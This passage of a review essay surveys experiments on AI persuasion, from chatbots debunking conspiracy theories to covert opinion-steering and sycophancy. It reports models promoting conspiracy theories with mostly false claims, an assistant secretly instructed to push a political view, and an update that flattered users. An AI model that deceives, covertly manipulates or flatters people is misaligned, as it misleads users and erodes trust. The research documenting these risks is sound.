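| 2 | One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| 2 | Dialogue about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the ban on facts and argument made a large difference. The model still told people that their theory was false, but it then used analogies, stories and sympathy, such as asking them to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and belief fell about a third as far as in the standard dialogue. Part of even that fall may not be due to persuasion, because people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time. This is probably why belief fell by 1.4 points in Study 2 among people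 who had only chatted about pets, firefighters or doctors.

Trust in a neutral machine cannot be the main explanation, because most of the effect remained when people were warned that the AI wanted to change their minds. Costello and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs by a similar amount. Trust does seem to help somewhat. When the researchers pooled Study 2 with the two 2024 experiments, the effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but the beliefs of people with fairly low trust still shifted by nearly 11 points.

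Rapport looks even less important. When the researchers told the model only to inform, it did much less to validate people and find common ground, but belief fell just as far. Dialogue is not essential either, since a single message written for the individual kept an estimated 79% of the full effect. A search engine or a reply on social media could deliver such a message far more easily than it could start a conversation.

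The experiments give stronger evidence that none of these ingredients is essential than that any of them is useless. Each comparison in Study 1 could reliably detect a difference of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, but could easily have missed a smaller one. For example, the warning about the AI's aims reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 6 points to an increase of 2.5. The estimate for the single message is also imprecise, and the message may have kept anywhere from 58% of the effect to all of it.

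"Facts" here includes evidence, sources and logical argument. The instruction behind the 3.8-point result removed all three together, so it is unclear which matters most. A chatbot that calls a theory false and then offers only analogies may also seem evasive, which would make it less persuasive for a different reason.

### How many people change their minds?

Suppose someone in Study 2 thinks that NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seems to wave where there is no wind, and her ratings match the group's averages. She first rates her belief at about 80, a little above "probably true". The model replies, as it did in one of the real conversations, that a rod along the flag's top edge held it out, and then addresses her other reasons. She finishes at 66. If she had talked about cats and dogs instead, she would have finished at about 79, so the conversation lowered her rating by about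 13 points. Afterwards, she would probably still say that NASA faked the landings, but with less conviction.

The share of people who cross the midpoint of the scale gives a better idea of how many give up a belief. Among those who began above 50, 23.1% ended below 50 after the standard dialogue in Study 2, and 16.5% did so in Study 1. The figure was 27.4% in the first of the 2024 experiments. Roughly three quarters or more therefore still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as not.

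In Study 1, the researchers asked participants to explain their reaction to the AI's comments. Excluding the version without facts, 1,058 people gave a usable answer, and 474 of them (45%) had kept their rating the same or raised it. The average fall of 11 points therefore combines some large drops with many small ones and many ratings that did not fall. People who had lowered their rating mostly credited the model's facts and logic, while those who hadn't often complained that its evidence was thin or that it was biased.

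The effect was smaller, but still present, among people strongly attached to their belief. Relative to the comparison group, belief in Study 2 fell by 9.8 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world and by 14.7 points among everyone else, though this difference could be due to chance. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was just under 6 points among those who gave the highest possible rating of importance. Having friends and relatives who shared the belief did not clearly reduce the effect.

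These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that believers simply don't want to know. But the researchers paid online volunteers to take part, and payment removes the main obstacle outside a study, which is getting believers to talk to the chatbot at all. The 2024 paper calls it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to do so. The study did not test people active in conspiracy groups, and it measured what people said they believed. There is less evidence on what people would do. Participants became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but their intention to join a protest in support of it, already low, did not clearly change.

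### Conspiracy theories about this week's news

If conversations with AI weaken conspiracy beliefs mainly by presenting facts, they should be less effective in the days after a shocking event, when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In total, 1,514 people who suspected a conspiracy either talked about it with a model, read a list of the known facts, or chatted about something else.

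In both experiments, belief fell about 7 points more after the debunking conversation than after the irrelevant one. It also fell about 6 points more than among people who read the list, so applying the available facts to what each person believed was much more effective than just giving people those facts.

The effect was roughly half as large as for older theories. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nobody knew anything about the gunman's motives, the model used less evidence than it does against older theories. It more often advised people to wait, asked what would change their minds and pointed them to reliable sources. This is consistent with *Just the Facts*, in which the weak version of the chatbot lacked both evidence and reasoning. A chatbot can still reason with people without giving them new information, for example by explaining that an unanswered question is not proof of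 a plot.

The follow-up results are mixed on whether one such conversation makes people slower to see a conspiracy in the next event. When police found a second gunman near Trump two months later, people who had had the debunking conversation were less inclined to think that the truth about the gunman would stay hidden. But the conversation about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks afterwards, although it did seem to lower belief in conspiracies in general by about 3 points.

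### From conspiracy theories to prejudice

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test than theories about hidden aliens, because they are old, bound up with people's identities and closely tied to hatred of a group. In January 2025, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reported an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories, for example that Jewish families secretly manipulate world events or that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the study.

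About half of the people who took the initial survey qualified to participate. Their reasons for believing varied widely. Among those who discussed the "Great Replacement", the idea that Jews are deliberately changing the make-up of the American population, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person. No leaflet could answer them all, which may explain why a model that can respond to whatever claim a person makes does better than a standard correction.

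Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to argue against it. The second talked with the same model about an unrelated topic, working from home. The third also talked with it about working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

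The debunking conversation cut belief by 13.1 points compared with the irrelevant one, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare warning. In all of these experiments, people might lower their ratings because they can guess what the researchers want. The warning made that obvious but cut belief less than a third as much as the debunking conversation, so guessing the study's purpose was evidently not enough to produce the full drop. Participants could still have exaggerated their change in belief to reward the model's effort.

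About a month later, Rabb and colleagues questioned 896 of the participants again and estimated that 49% of the immediate change remained. The people who had talked through their belief had mostly kept their doubts. Their average rating was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 a month later. The estimate was only 49% largely because belief had also fallen in the comparison groups, narrowing the gap between the groups.

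Across the whole sample, the conversation had no detectable effect on how favourably people rated Jews. Most participants had not rated them unfavourably beforehand, so there was little dislike to reduce. Among the 266 who had given a rating below 50, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the group that discussed working from home. That was an increase of about a quarter, which implies that these people started at around 29 on average and would still have been well below 50 afterwards.

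This is the most encouraging evidence so far that correcting a falsehood can reduce hatred. But the study had fewer than 300 participants across three groups, and a month later the groups' attitudes to Jews no longer differed significantly when compared directly. The warmer ratings may also have come from positive things the model said about Jews while it argued, rather than from participants losing the conspiracy belief. And the conversation worked less well on participants with the most conspiratorial and antisemitic views, who matter most for reducing extremism.

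Correcting facts may not be the only way for a chatbot to change attitudes to a group. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of short conversation in three experiments with 1,358 people. A role-play with the model raised support for refugees by 9.7 percentage points and support for related policies by 5.7. Stories and appeals to empathy did little against conspiracy theories, but a person who feels distant from refugees may not have a false belief to correct.

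### Closer views without more respect

Most political hostility does not rest on a conspiracy theory. People dislike the other party partly because they disagree with it, so bringing their opinions closer might make them respect each other more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that checked this, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools handle controversial social and political topics.

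GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways: a general message, a message adapted to the person's traits and beliefs, a direct six-turn debate, or a "motivational interview", in which the model drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind. Opinions mostly moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the other side. The motivational interview did not work on immigration. Neither adapting the message to the person nor having a conversation was clearly more persuasive than the general message.

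The researchers then asked whether people who held the opposite view were reasonable and deserved respect. On immigration, participants' answers did not become more favorable, even though they had moved closer to the opposite view. Respect increased only after the two interactive versions on schools, in which the model had often used tolerance of different views as an argument for a policy and so had in effect argued for respect too.

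In earlier work by Argyle and colleagues, a model that helped people phrase their side of a political argument more considerately had the reverse effect, increasing respect for opponents without changing anyone's opinion. Ideological and affective polarisation therefore seem to need different treatment.

People may be more receptive to an opposing argument if they think an AI wrote it. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read the same argument against their own position, but some thought a person had written it and others thought an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI were more open to it, and they regarded the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. They were also more willing to share the argument and look for more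 information in the third experiment, and felt less animosity towards the other side in the fourth.

This can be consistent with the finding that debunking does not depend on trust in a neutral machine, because participants in the debunking experiments had already agreed to hear the argument out. People on a phone first decide whether to keep reading, and a reputation for neutrality would matter to that decision. The reputation would help a false message as much as a true one, and it may not survive once political campaigns routinely use AI.

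### Has anyone tried this with extremists?

Costello, Rabb and colleagues also measured support for political violence in their experiment after Kirk's death, and the debunking conversation did not change it. Average support was about 12, close to the bottom of the scale, in both the debunking group and the group that had an irrelevant conversation. As in the feed experiments, support had little room to fall, so researchers who want to reduce it need to study people who support violence.

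No controlled trial appears to have tested AI debunking on members of a violent movement. Kevin Blasiak of the Vienna University of Technology, who works with violence-prevention organisations, wrote that conversational AI was "largely empirically untested" in this field. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) reports that practitioners at his workshops unanimously wanted chatbots to support human relationships rather than replace them. They feared that one misjudged message, or discovering that a supposed person was a machine, could permanently put someone off seeking help.

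The closest thing to a field test comes from Indonesia and the Philippines. *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* (Champion, 2026) describes Aldous, a chatbot that the company Mythos Labs provided in 2025 to programmes for 52 former members of Islamic State and two South-East Asian jihadist groups. They could write to it on WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger, and 80% did, even though they knew that programme administrators would see their messages. According to the company, 61% showed lower risk after three months and nobody showed higher risk.

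Those figures are almost no help in judging whether Aldous works. The men were already in rehabilitation programmes, which may have lowered their risk on their own, and the company reports no comparison group. Aldous also produces risk assessments for the staff. If the 61% is based on those, the same product provided both the treatment and the measurement. A former prisoner who knows that officials will read his messages also has a strong reason to sound reformed.

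Reoffending would be a more convincing measure, but it is too rare. Champion cites a database of 629 people convicted of terrorism offences in American courts between 2001 and 2020. Twenty of them offended again, 11 of those after leaving prison, and none of the new offences was a terrorist act. If 2% of a more dangerous group would return to terrorism and a chatbot halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 people with the chatbot and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 52 people, they would expect about one relapse if the chatbot did nothing and half of one if it worked. Trials will therefore have to rely on intermediate signs such as friendships, work and support for violence, preferably judged by assessors who do not know who used the chatbot.

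Other projects try to intervene earlier. CAPRI, a French service for families who fear that a relative is radicalising, has a chatbot that answers questions and refers serious cases to professionals. About 50 people use it each month, and the service estimates that a fifth of them really need help. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan by ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that AI developers already use to direct people in crisis to helplines. The company is developing a tool that would send ChatGPT users who show signs of violent extremism to a specialised chatbot and to human support. In April 2026 the tool was still in testing, with no release date.

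Such a scheme would at least reach people who had not volunteered for a study, because they would already be talking to a chatbot about what angers them. General-purpose models may be able to do some of this themselves. In tests for *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, talked to ten chatbots while posing as users drifting towards hatred and violence. One of the ten, Anthropic's Claude, consistently steered the conversation away from escalation, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*. Because researchers played the users, the tests could not show whether a chatbot's replies would change an angry person's mind.

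## Does AI persuasion favour the truth, and how strong is it outside the laboratory?

The chatbots in the debunking experiments argued against conspiracy theories because researchers told them to, and anyone with access to a model can tell it to do the opposite. This is a minor worry if true arguments are more convincing than false ones, because people who hear both will tend to believe the truth. If they are not, AI persuasion mostly helps whoever writes the instructions and can get people to listen.

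### Can a chatbot talk people into a conspiracy theory?

In 2026 some of the researchers behind the debunking experiments reported four more experiments, with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false, and in three of the experiments the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

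Both the standard version of GPT-4o and one retrained to refuse as little as possible changed average belief about as much when promoting a theory as when debunking it. The fourth experiment compared four newer models, and the table shows what happened when the researchers told them to promote a theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Supporting claims that were false |
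|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

With the instruction to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Gemini was therefore more persuasive against the theories, while Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive for them. GPT-5.2 disregarded the instruction to promote a theory in most conversations and argued against it. (Not every theory was plainly false. Some participants named a laboratory origin for COVID-19.)

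Truth did have two advantages. Debunking produced more very large changes of mind than promotion, even where the average changes were equal. It also had more effect on what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion by Claude, Grok or Gemini, it rose by at most 9 points, and those rises could be due to chance. People may hesitate to repeat in public something they have half come to believe, though they might act differently on a real account.

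The researchers also found a way to limit the damage. After the AI had promoted a theory, they told participants that it might have used false information, then had a fresh copy of GPT-4o read the transcript and rebut the false claims. In all four experiments, whichever model had done the persuading, belief typically ended up lower than it had been at the start. But this correction was close to ideal, because it came at once, dealt with the exact claims participants had just read, and followed an admission of possible deception. Someone misled by a chatbot at home has none of these advantages.

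The other remedy was to require the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked as well as before, while promotion became much weaker. In about 15% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, the model did not really try, and it often began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did try, it was still 64% as persuasive as before. It did so by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which a fact-checker checking claims one by one would miss.

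The evidence for this rule is narrower than the evidence for the correction. The researchers tested the rule only on GPT-4o, and they compared participants across separate experiments instead of randomly assigning them to a version with or without it. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the rule, but the three other new models did not. Developers can apparently build a preference for the truth into a capable model, but most had not done so to this extent.

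All of these participants were undecided, and people who already hold a view may respond differently. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment testing whether GPT-4 could strengthen or weaken the opinions of 1,968 such people on issues like housing and immigration. It made them less confident for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. This may be because people already know the best arguments for their own side.

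This result is mildly reassuring about extremism, which depends on certainty. But a chatbot can lower confidence in a sound opinion as easily as in a foolish one, so it is not evidence that AI persuasion favours the truth.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

The most thorough evidence on the mechanism comes from a 2025 British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They analysed 76,977 responses from adults who had discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the person, and counted the checkable claims in each conversation.

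The most effective of the eight instructions was to give people information. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for "be as persuasive as you can". Instructions based on psychological theories did less well, and two of them, reframing the issue in terms of the person's moral values and drawing out their experiences, did worse than the basic instruction. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. As in the debunking experiments, most of the persuasion came from facts, or from claims that looked like facts.

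Training mattered even more, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In one method, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion, then had the chatbot produce at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This is close to the way developers train assistants on human ratings, but with replies scored for persuasion. The method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-source models achieved without it, and made a model small enough for a laptop at least as persuasive as GPT-4o had been in August 2024.

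Telling the model about a participant's opinions, or their age, sex and politics, added only 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5, much less than the reputation of personal data suggests. People tell a chatbot their objections during the conversation anyway, so personal data may have little to add. Larger models were more persuasive, but by only about 1.6 points for ten times as much computing.

Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Conversations using the most persuasive combinations contained about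 four times as many claims as average, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If this is right, an honest persuader loses no persuasiveness by refusing to lie, but it may run out of relevant things to say sooner than one that can make up facts.

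However, telling models to persuade with facts does not make all of them more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found no overall gain from this kind of instruction. It slightly increased the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but nearly halved that of GPT-5, from 20 percentage points to 11. The use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views, while suggesting an action, such as ringing a state representative, was associated with larger changes. Chatbots may make such suggestions mainly to people who are already being persuaded, so this does not show that the suggestions caused the changes.

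### AI against people who persuade for a living

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against world-class debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Listeners in Britain typed messages to either a person or a model, without being told which, for about 14 minutes on one of ten policies. The table shows how much listeners' opinions changed compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them than people did.

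| Persuader | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues and researched them for about eight paid hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool that showed what AI would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |

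The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuader in each expert group won £1,000. None of the 275 persuaders outside the canvasser group had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

AI had a large advantage in how much and how fast it could write. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the models wrote 294 words and began almost at once. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, the models' estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

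Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' lead to the number of claims they make. Slowing the models down cut that number from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims explains much of the pattern, but probably not all of it, because the slowed models were only as persuasive as the coached debaters despite making more than twice as many claims. The debaters made fewer than five. Humans seem to persuade more with each claim, presumably because good debaters choose their claims better.

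Listeners were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt lied to.

Five to ten months later, the average shift from an AI conversation had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from a human one from 7.3 to almost nothing. The earlier British experiments had found that 36–42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. Both results are less encouraging than the first debunking experiments, in which belief in the debunked claims had barely recovered after two months. Perhaps someone who learns why the flag on the moon seemed to wave has a specific reason to keep believing the landing was real, while people keep hearing new arguments about policy. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

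The contest was also limited to typed persuasion by strangers. A trusted friend, or the same canvasser at the front door, might be more persuasive.

### From opinions to actions

Because changing a survey answer requires no sacrifice, the same researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. People talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser whose company had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and AI raised them by 21.3 pence. When people received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

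Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

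How much a version of the chatbot changed opinions was unrelated to how many signatures it produced. Giving information was among the best methods for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The conversations changed the opinions of people who had not supported a cause, but got signatures mainly from people who already supported it.

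This matters for extremism, where people's opinions and actions also don't always match. A group that wants recruits may not need to convert anyone, because it could find people who already sympathise and use a chatbot to get them to act. Signing a petition about animal welfare is very different from joining a violent movement, so we should not assume that a 20-point effect on one would carry over to the other. But most studies of AI persuasion measure only opinions, so they would miss this kind of influence.

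### Is a chatbot stronger than a campaign advertisement?

Campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion, so AI should be compared with their current methods. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a 30- to 60-second video, of a type that campaigns really use, in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Compared with an unrelated video, it raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 points.

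AI reduced support for a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points. The advertisement would have reduced it by about 5.9 points, but that figure is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank screen. The researchers instead used the result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

The typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, which takes far longer than a one-minute video, so the immigration video may well have been more persuasive per minute. Both effects were also measured immediately after the exposure. Voters are probably harder to move on candidates than on a single policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards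 her, though it used a different measure.

The larger problem is that an advertisement interrupts people who are watching something else. A chatbot has to wait until somebody talks to it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In every experiment so far, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes while its owner quietly tries to change their minds.

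They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone version, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment proper, which ran from August to the end of September 2026:

1. One group kept the ordinary assistant.
2. For another group, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject would fit naturally.
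3. A further group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers chose basic income as the topic to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, and it is easy to bring up when somebody mentions work, money or AI.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. After the open conversation, the average person would be further towards the chatbot's side than about 64% of people who had not had one, compared with about 51% for the covert treatment. On a simple question about support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and the covert treatment by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

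Part of the explanation is that basic income hardly ever came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert assistant had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but by the end 40% had still never seen it mentioned. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations.

But rarity is not enough to account for the result. The hidden instruction increased the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, its effect on those people was

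$$\frac{\text{average effect on everyone}}{\text{extra share who met the argument}} = \frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Had rarity been the only difference, the average effect would have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those who gave it few, and were no more persuaded.

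The covert argument was also short. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared in the middle of a discussion of something else. Judging by the British evidence, a chatbot that argues this way will be unpersuasive.

Although this attempt was restrained, people with the covert assistant were somewhat more likely to call it biased and to say it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it less during the experiment. A company that pushed harder would persuade people more but also make them more suspicious, and outsiders could catch it by asking its chatbot the same questions every week.

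Velez and colleagues tested one issue for two months, using an AI model with one cautious instruction and no special training for persuasion. Their participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week and knew they were in a study. A determined company or government could have a larger effect. But most political subjects are harder to slip into a conversation than basic income, and opinions on them are more settled.

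Another test on the same platform is more worrying. During the first four weeks, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably. This shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore change opinions when the person is already talking about the subject.

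### Who receives a correction?

The finding about openings limits both the harm and the good that chatbots can do. Someone who never mentions politics to a chatbot is fairly safe from its political influence, but the chatbot also cannot reach that person to correct a false belief, because truthful persuasion needs an opening too and annoys people just as much when it is forced. The debunking experiments avoided this problem by paying believers to discuss their theory, whereas outside such experiments people who do not seek a correction will rarely receive one.

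Politics comes up in a small share of chatbot conversations, but those conversations can still involve many people. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics or social issues of any kind. In a survey of 2,499 people in Britain, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

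People who ask AI about politics seem to learn something useful. In trials with 2,858 people in Britain, conversations with ordinary chatbots improved political knowledge about as much as searching the web did.

So how well chatbots answer the questions people actually ask probably matters more than any campaign to spread the truth by chatbot. Some of those questions would come from people who already suspect a plot. If a man asks whether a vaccine contains a microchip, he has raised the subject himself, and a truthful model needs no hidden instruction to tell him that it doesn't.

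### Does a warning help?

People who cannot judge an AI's claims might still be wary of them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice before a political conversation with a language model. The notice explained that people can prompt these models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice reduced the change in opinions by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue had no detectable further effect.

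Halving the effect with a one-paragraph warning is a good result, and the warning would be easy to require. But it might also make people resist true claims. Participants' trust in AI in general did not fall detectably, which is a hopeful sign, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning weakens helpful persuasion.

In the debunking experiments, a similar warning weakened the effect only slightly, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that factual correction works as well with a warning as without one.

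### What if both sides use AI?

Rival campaigns will both use this technology. The closest evidence on what happens then comes from people who talked to a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory and then had a second AI conversation that corrected it. The correction more than undid the damage, so a second conversation can reverse the first when the same person has both. None of these experiments had two rival chatbots compete for the same people over weeks, with each side free to choose whom it approached and how often.

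An invented example shows why that would matter. Chatbots spread a false story to 300 of 1,000 undecided people and raise each one's belief in it by 20 points. A correction with equally good arguments, spread by equally good models, lowers belief by 20 points but reaches only 50 of them. Across the 1,000 people, the story raises average belief by 6 points and the correction lowers it by only 1, because the story reached more people.

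We can only guess what determines who finds more listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rich campaigns and governments could gain most, since they can pay for the best systems and for access to people. If everyone can use the best systems, power may pass to the companies that own them, which can decide what positions the systems may be used to promote. They also think cheap and skilful persuasion could help small charities and local activists against better-funded opponents.

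The owners will hold the power only if their models have no good substitute, and the British experiments with small open-source models suggest that substitutes exist. If a laptop model with the right training can match a leading model of the year before, a group that wants to spread lies doesn't need a company's permission, and a careful developer's refusal protects only the people who use that developer's chatbot. But the group still has to get people to talk to its model.

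The researchers who studied conspiracy promotion are more hopeful, because debunking changed what people said they would post far more than promotion did. Public discussion might therefore become more accurate even if private beliefs moved equally in both directions. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on hypothetical posts and assumes that people do the posting, rather than automated accounts with no reputation to lose.

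Both sides would have to keep persuading people, because the effects fade. In the covert experiment, opinions had moved most among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey. They had moved much less among those whose last opening could have been up to a week earlier. This is weak evidence, because it compares people by what they happened to talk about, but it agrees with the follow-ups, where most of the effect of a single conversation had gone within months. An occasional conversation with a campaign's chatbot is therefore unlikely to have a lasting effect on anyone's politics, but an assistant that someone consults every day has far more opportunities to influence them.

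## Do everyday chatbots make their users more extreme?

Most people who use an AI assistant every day use one that nobody has instructed to change their minds. It could still make them more extreme by agreeing with them. Someone who mildly dislikes immigrants may come to dislike them strongly if the assistant tells him every week that he has a point. But an assistant can also draw on more knowledge than most of its users have, and its answers may include facts that make them reconsider.

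### How approval turns into agreement

Developers train assistants to give the answers that human raters prefer, and raters sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically what happens next. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this training.) In their idealised version, training changes the probability of each possible answer according to the rule

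$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{before}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\beta r}$$

where *r* is the score that predicts how much raters will like the answer, and β is how hard the developers push for high scores.

Suppose a user writes that vaccines cause autism. Before this training, the model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest, and agreement scores one point more than correction. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, or about 2.7, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. Training harder on the same ratings raises that to 65% with β at 2 and 83% with β at 3. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would be much safer, since training with β at 1 would raise that to just under 3%.

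All this assumes that agreement scores higher, which is often untrue. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available scoring models rated them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of candidates, agreement became more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Correct answers therefore usually scored higher, though the test covered only factual questions.

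Raters may like an agreeable answer because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. For the second reason, Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy gets worse when users rate the answers to their own questions, as they do with a thumbs-up button. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but people in a small trial liked it and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, so it launched the update. It began withdrawing the update within days.

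### How repeated agreement could harden a view

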